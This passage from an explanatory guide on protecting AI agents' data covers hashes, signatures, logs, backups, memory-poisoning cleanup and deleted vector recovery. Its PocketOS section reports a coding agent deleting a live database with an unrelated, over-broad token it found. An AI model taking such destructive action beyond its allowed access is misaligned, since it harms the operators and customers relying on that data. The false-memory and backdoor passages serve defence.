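| Limit the agent's permissions | Six agencies, NIST, OWASP | Indirect, from incidents such as the over-broad token in Amazon's build system |
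| Encrypt stored data | NSA | Well-studied mathematics, for a thief who has the disk but not the key |

Indirect evidence is enough for some of these measures because they work regardless of the model's output. A payment service will reject an expired token, and an agent with no refund tool can't issue refunds. Experiments matter more for measures that depend on judgement, such as human approval. The agencies want a person to approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, while NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It compares this to an attack in which a thief floods someone's phone with login requests until the person accepts one. The two positions are compatible if approval requests are rare, but neither document gives the number of requests at which people stop paying attention.

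## How can altered or deleted data be detected and restored?

An operator can detect a change in an agent's data by comparing the data with an earlier record, and can undo it by restoring an earlier copy. Neither method works if whoever changed the data could also alter the record or delete the copy.

### Hashes, signatures, version histories and logs

The simplest record is a hash of the data, which any edit would change. The shop could compute a hash of the refund agent's system prompt after each approved edit, store it on another system, and have a program recompute the hash every hour and compare it with the stored one. If someone raises the refund limit from £100 to £1,000, the two hashes will no longer match. The mismatch doesn't show who made the edit or what the old text was. An intruder who can also overwrite the stored hash can hide the edit.

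A digital signature is harder to replace than a hash. The manager who approves a prompt uses a private key to compute a signature from the prompt's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who alters the prompt can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact text, not that the text is true. A manager can sign a policy with the wrong return period by mistake. The NSA guidance makes the same point about signed records of a file's origin, which help establish where the content came from but not that it is "true". Old signatures also stay valid, so an intruder could replace the refund policy with last year's more generous signed version. To prevent this, the signature should cover a version number, and the agent's program should reject any version older than the last one it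 loaded.

A version history keeps the earlier texts themselves, so staff can see what an edit changed and reverse it.

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The operator can make tampering visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 5, 8 and 3 give the hashes 05, 43 and 04. If someone later changes the 8 to a 9, the hashes become 05, 44 and 11, so the final hash exposes a change in the middle of the log. An intruder who controls the log can recompute all the hashes, so the shop needs to send the latest one regularly to a place the intruder can't reach, such as another company's server.

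| Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash stored elsewhere | Any change to the text | Who made the change, and what the old text said |
| Digital signature | A change by anyone without the private key | A false statement that somebody signed, or the return of an old version |
| Version history | What changed and when, and usually which account changed it | Edits that bypass the program that saves versions |
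| Append-only log with linked hashes | An altered, missing or reordered entry | Events that nobody logged, and false entries that the agent logged normally |

An agent's memory changes all day, so a hash of the whole store would soon stop matching. The shop could instead record a hash of each note in the log as the agent saves it, then check that every note in memory matches an entry. This would expose a note that an attacker wrote straight into the database, but not a false claim that the agent had saved from an email.

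### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send Railway a single deletion request, but the volume held the live data.

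When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. That explanation fits the events, but a model's account of its own action is weak evidence of the cause because the model generates it afterwards.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could delete anything. He also says that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that tokens limited to one project already existed, but that this one covered the whole account and Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent used an AWS key and then looked for the backups. Both first-hand accounts contradict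 this, since they describe a Railway token and one request.

Deleting a volume at Railway also deleted the backups attached to it, so the agent erased the backups without having to look for them. Railway's documentation had warned of this since at least February. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers spent Saturday rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on record and kept billing them.

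Crane wrote that account before he knew how the recovery would end. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and describes it as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back "with all their data" and that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups for every customer. He says the deletion had made backups "look unavailable" on the customer's page. So the agent deleted the database and every recent backup that PocketOS could reach, but not every copy. Nobody outside the two companies has checked that the recovery was complete. PocketOS had run on old data for about three days, and neither account explains how it combined the recovered records with bookings made in the meantime.

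### Backups that the agent can't delete

PocketOS was saved by copies that its own token apparently couldn't destroy. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent's credentials delete the live data, by mistake or in an attacker's hands. If one command also deletes the backups, the chance of losing everything is still 1%, however many backups there are. If deleting the backups takes a different credential, and they have an independent 1% chance of being unusable when the operator needs them, the chance of losing everything is

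0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The two chances are independent only if the agent can't find the second credential, so it must not sit in a file on the same computer.

The shop could use a backup service in a separate account to copy the refund agent's data every night. The service would need permission to read the data, and the agent would need no access to the copies. Some storage services can also lock a file for a set period, so even an administrator can't delete it early.

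Railway's current guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It recommends saving a nightly copy in separate storage and says this copy will survive anything that happens to the project. But its example creates that storage inside the same project, where a token for the whole account might be able to delete it too. Storage at a different company would be safer.

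After the incident, Railway began delaying all deletions by 48 hours, including those requested by programs, and it also delays the deletion of backups. This would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It might not be enough if data is deleted at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later.

The delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. In the Railway forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer with the username docrocket-mad described losing a business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The volume still existed, so Railway's safeguards for deleted volumes didn't apply, and the customer had no scheduled backups. An agent with a database password could do the same damage without permission to delete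 a volume.

### A false memory found after 37 days

Backups are less useful against poisoning because they copy false entries along with genuine ones. Suppose the shop backs up the refund agent's memory every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. On day 3, the agent saves a false note about Maya, which does no visible harm until a later session recalls it. By the time an employee finds the note on day 40, every remaining backup contains it.

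| Day | What happens | Oldest backup | Clean backups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The shop makes its last backup without the false note | From before day 2 | All |
| 3 | The agent saves the false note | From before day 2 | All but the newest |
| 32 | The day 2 backup reaches its limit, and the shop deletes it | Day 3 | None |
| 40 | An employee finds the note | Day 10 | None |

To have a clean copy on day 40, the shop would have had to keep the day 2 backup for 38 days. In general, it needs

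retention ≥ time from saving to discovery + time between backups

which here is 37 + 1 = 38 days. The shop can't know the first number in advance.

Keeping a few old copies is cheaper than keeping every daily one. Railway's scheduled backups keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. A shop that had used the monthly schedule for long enough would still have a clean copy on day 40. But that copy could date from nearly a month before the attack, and restoring it would erase every genuine note added since then. On Railway, restoring one of these backups also deletes all newer backups, so the shop should first save a copy of the current data elsewhere. Railway's point-in-time recovery avoids this by rebuilding the database beside the original, but it reaches back only about four weeks.

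Provenance lets the shop remove the false note and keep the rest. Suppose each note's record includes the message it came from and any earlier notes the agent used. An investigator traces the false note to an email and searches for everything else that depends on it:

- Note 1, from the email, says that Maya's refunds need no photograph.
- Note 2, from day 12, says that the agent refunded Maya without a photograph "as usual". It depends on note 1.
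- Note 3, a summary from day 20, combines note 1 with a genuine note that Maya prefers email.

The shop deletes notes 1 and 2 and rewrites the summary from the genuine note. Deleting only note 1 would have left two notes that still supported the false rule. Yang and colleagues observed this problem in their tests of memory systems.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* stresses the importance of logging changes to memory, which would supply part of this record. Recording dependencies between notes is harder, because the program around the model can list the notes that were in the context when the agent wrote a new one but can't determine which of them influenced the wording. A search based on that list will miss few false notes but will also flag many sound ones.

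Without provenance, the shop would have to read everything the agent saved since its last clean copy. At 1,000 conversations a week, the agent handles about 5,300 in 37 days. If one in five conversations leaves a note, the shop would have to check more than 1,000 notes, and a well-written false one may still go unnoticed.

### Restoring the refund agent

The order of repairs matters, because an intruder who still has access can undo them, and an agent with altered instructions can write new false notes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers replacing keys, cleaning data, retraining from trusted versions and testing before the system returns to service. For the refund agent, a sensible order would be:

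1. **Stop writes.** The shop suspends refunds, saved notes and document updates, and sends customers to staff. It also copies the current data for investigators. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises stopping ongoing harm first, with measures that the operator can reverse.
2. **Replace credentials.** Staff cancel every key the intruder could have reached and issue new ones from a computer they trust.
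3. **Restore the configuration.** They load the last approved system prompt, tool list and permissions, then check the signatures and version numbers.
4. **Clean memory and documents.** They use provenance to remove false entries, or restore an old copy and add back the genuine changes.
5. **Rebuild the embeddings.** The embedding model processes the clean text again. Restoring old vectors could bring back one that an attacker had altered while leaving its text intact.
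6. **Retrain if needed.** If false records reached the training data, the shop goes back to a model from before that training.
7. **Test behaviour.** Staff try ordinary claims, claims without photographs and claims above £100, with the payment tool disconnected. They should also repeat the request that exposed the attack.

Even if the agent passes, it could still have a backdoor that none of the tests triggers.

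A shop that has never practised these steps may discover during an emergency that its backup doesn't work. Railway's guide treats a backup that nobody has restored as unverified. It suggests restoring a copy into a spare database, comparing it with the live database, and recording how long the restoration took and how old the copy was. If the restoration takes six hours and the copy is a day old, the shop can expect to be without the agent for at least six hours and to lose up to a day of notes.

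Restoring data repairs only the shop's own systems. If a thief has copied Maya's address, restoring her note doesn't delete the thief's copy. If the agent has refunded £640 for a mixer that was never broken, the shop has to ask the payment service, the bank or a court to help recover the money.

Restoring old records can lead to a refund being paid twice. Suppose the agent refunds £40 for a kettle on day 10, and the shop later restores its order records from day 2. The restored records don't show the refund, so the customer could claim it again. The shop therefore has to compare its restored records with the payment service's before it lets the agent pay anyone. PocketOS had a similar mismatch when Stripe was billing customers who were missing from PocketOS's database.

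### Deleted embeddings that stay on disk

Deleting a note may leave its embedding behind. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one vector and moves along the links towards the query. Removing a vector would break links that other searches need, so the database often keeps the vector, marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

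In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether someone who copied the index files could recover deleted vectors. They put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each of three systems and deleted 500.

| System | What happened to the deleted vectors |
|---|---|
| ChromaDB | The researchers read all 500 from the index file, almost unchanged |
| FAISS | The index type they tested has no delete function, so all 500 remained |
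| Weaviate | They couldn't read the file format; the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion |

The evidence is strong for ChromaDB. For FAISS, it shows that an application can hide a record from users without removing it from the index. The larger Weaviate files are consistent with vectors remaining on disk but don't prove it, and a later clean-up might have removed any vectors that remained. The tests didn't cover Pinecone or Qdrant, two other widely used systems.

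Vec2text can turn deleted vectors back into text. In tests, it recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from 98 biographies of living people. From 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers.

Some of these details could have been the inversion model's guesses, so the researchers ran two checks. They selected 50 deleted texts with names or places that appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and vec2text still recovered a detail from nine of them. They also gave vec2text 200 vectors of random numbers. It produced a person's name for 42% of them, but never a surname from a real entry in the test set.

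Vec2text recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care records until the researchers trained it on medical text. It also did very badly on vectors from an OpenAI embedding model. Chakraborttii and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a thief doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, because the reconstructions still scored as similar to the originals when compared using other embedding models. But they had already recovered that text with the right model, so the scores don't show whether a thief could recover it with the wrong one.

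One proposed remedy, epoch key rotation, encrypts the deleted vectors and then destroys the key. It took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds for rebuilding the index from the remaining records. Afterwards, vec2text recovered nothing. The system also signs a record of the event for auditors.

The researchers rate rebuilding the index as no protection, because a thief might have copied it earlier. But they acknowledge that vectors copied before a key rotation also remain readable, so neither method protects against an earlier theft. Key rotation is faster and leaves a signed record, whereas a rebuild removes the dead entries from the index. An operator could rotate the key immediately and rebuild the index at night.

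Destroying the key can fail the same way as deleting the vector. If the system keeps its keys in SQLite, a common small database, an ordinary delete command can leave the key readable on disk. The researchers recommend storing keys in separate hardware or overwriting them. The signed record would look the same even if a copy of the key survived, because the signature shows only what the operator's software reported.

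### Backups as a second copy to steal

A backup can contain everything a thief wants from the live system, along with data the live system no longer has, and often fewer people monitor it. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered text from a backup of the index just as well as from the original. The shop should therefore encrypt its backups, keep the key elsewhere and restrict who can read them, as it does with the live data.

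Keeping backups longer makes poisoning easier to repair but theft more harmful. If the shop keeps nightly copies for 90 days instead of 30, it can still find a clean copy when a false note goes unnoticed for 89 days. But if Maya deletes the note about staying with her sister, it remains in the backups for up to 90 days, where a thief could still find it.

A backup may still hold personal data that someone wants erased. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that this right extends to backups and cite European guidelines from 2019. Those guidelines concern the removal of results from search engines, so they are weak support for a rule about backups. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's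 Office, accepts that erased data may stay in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, if the organisation doesn't use the data in the meantime and tells the person what will happen to it.

The shop can reduce the conflict by setting different retention limits for different data. Its system prompt and refund policies contain no customer information, so the shop can keep every version of them for years. Customer notes and their embeddings need a shorter limit, and the shop can compensate by checking new notes more often.

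The shop could also encrypt each customer's notes in the backups with a separate key. When Maya asks for erasure, the shop destroys her key, and her notes become unreadable in every backup at once. This is easier than encrypting the live index, because nobody needs to search a backup. But the shop also has to back up the keys, since losing them would make all the notes unreadable, and an old copy of the key store would bring Maya's key back. The shop therefore has to delete old copies of the keys much sooner than old copies of the notes.

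Append-only logs raise the same difficulty, because the operator can't erase an entry without breaking the chain of hashes. According to the NSA guidance, operators may need to delete old material from such a log. The shop could keep the text of each note outside the log and record only a hash of the text combined with a long random number. When it deletes the text and the number, the chain stays intact and the remaining hash reveals nothing useful. Without the random number, a thief could hash likely sentences about Maya until one matched.

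Restoring any backup can also bring back erased notes. The shop needs a list of erasure requests, stored apart from the backups and containing only customer numbers, note numbers and dates. After restoring an old copy, the shop has to delete the listed notes again before the agent starts work.
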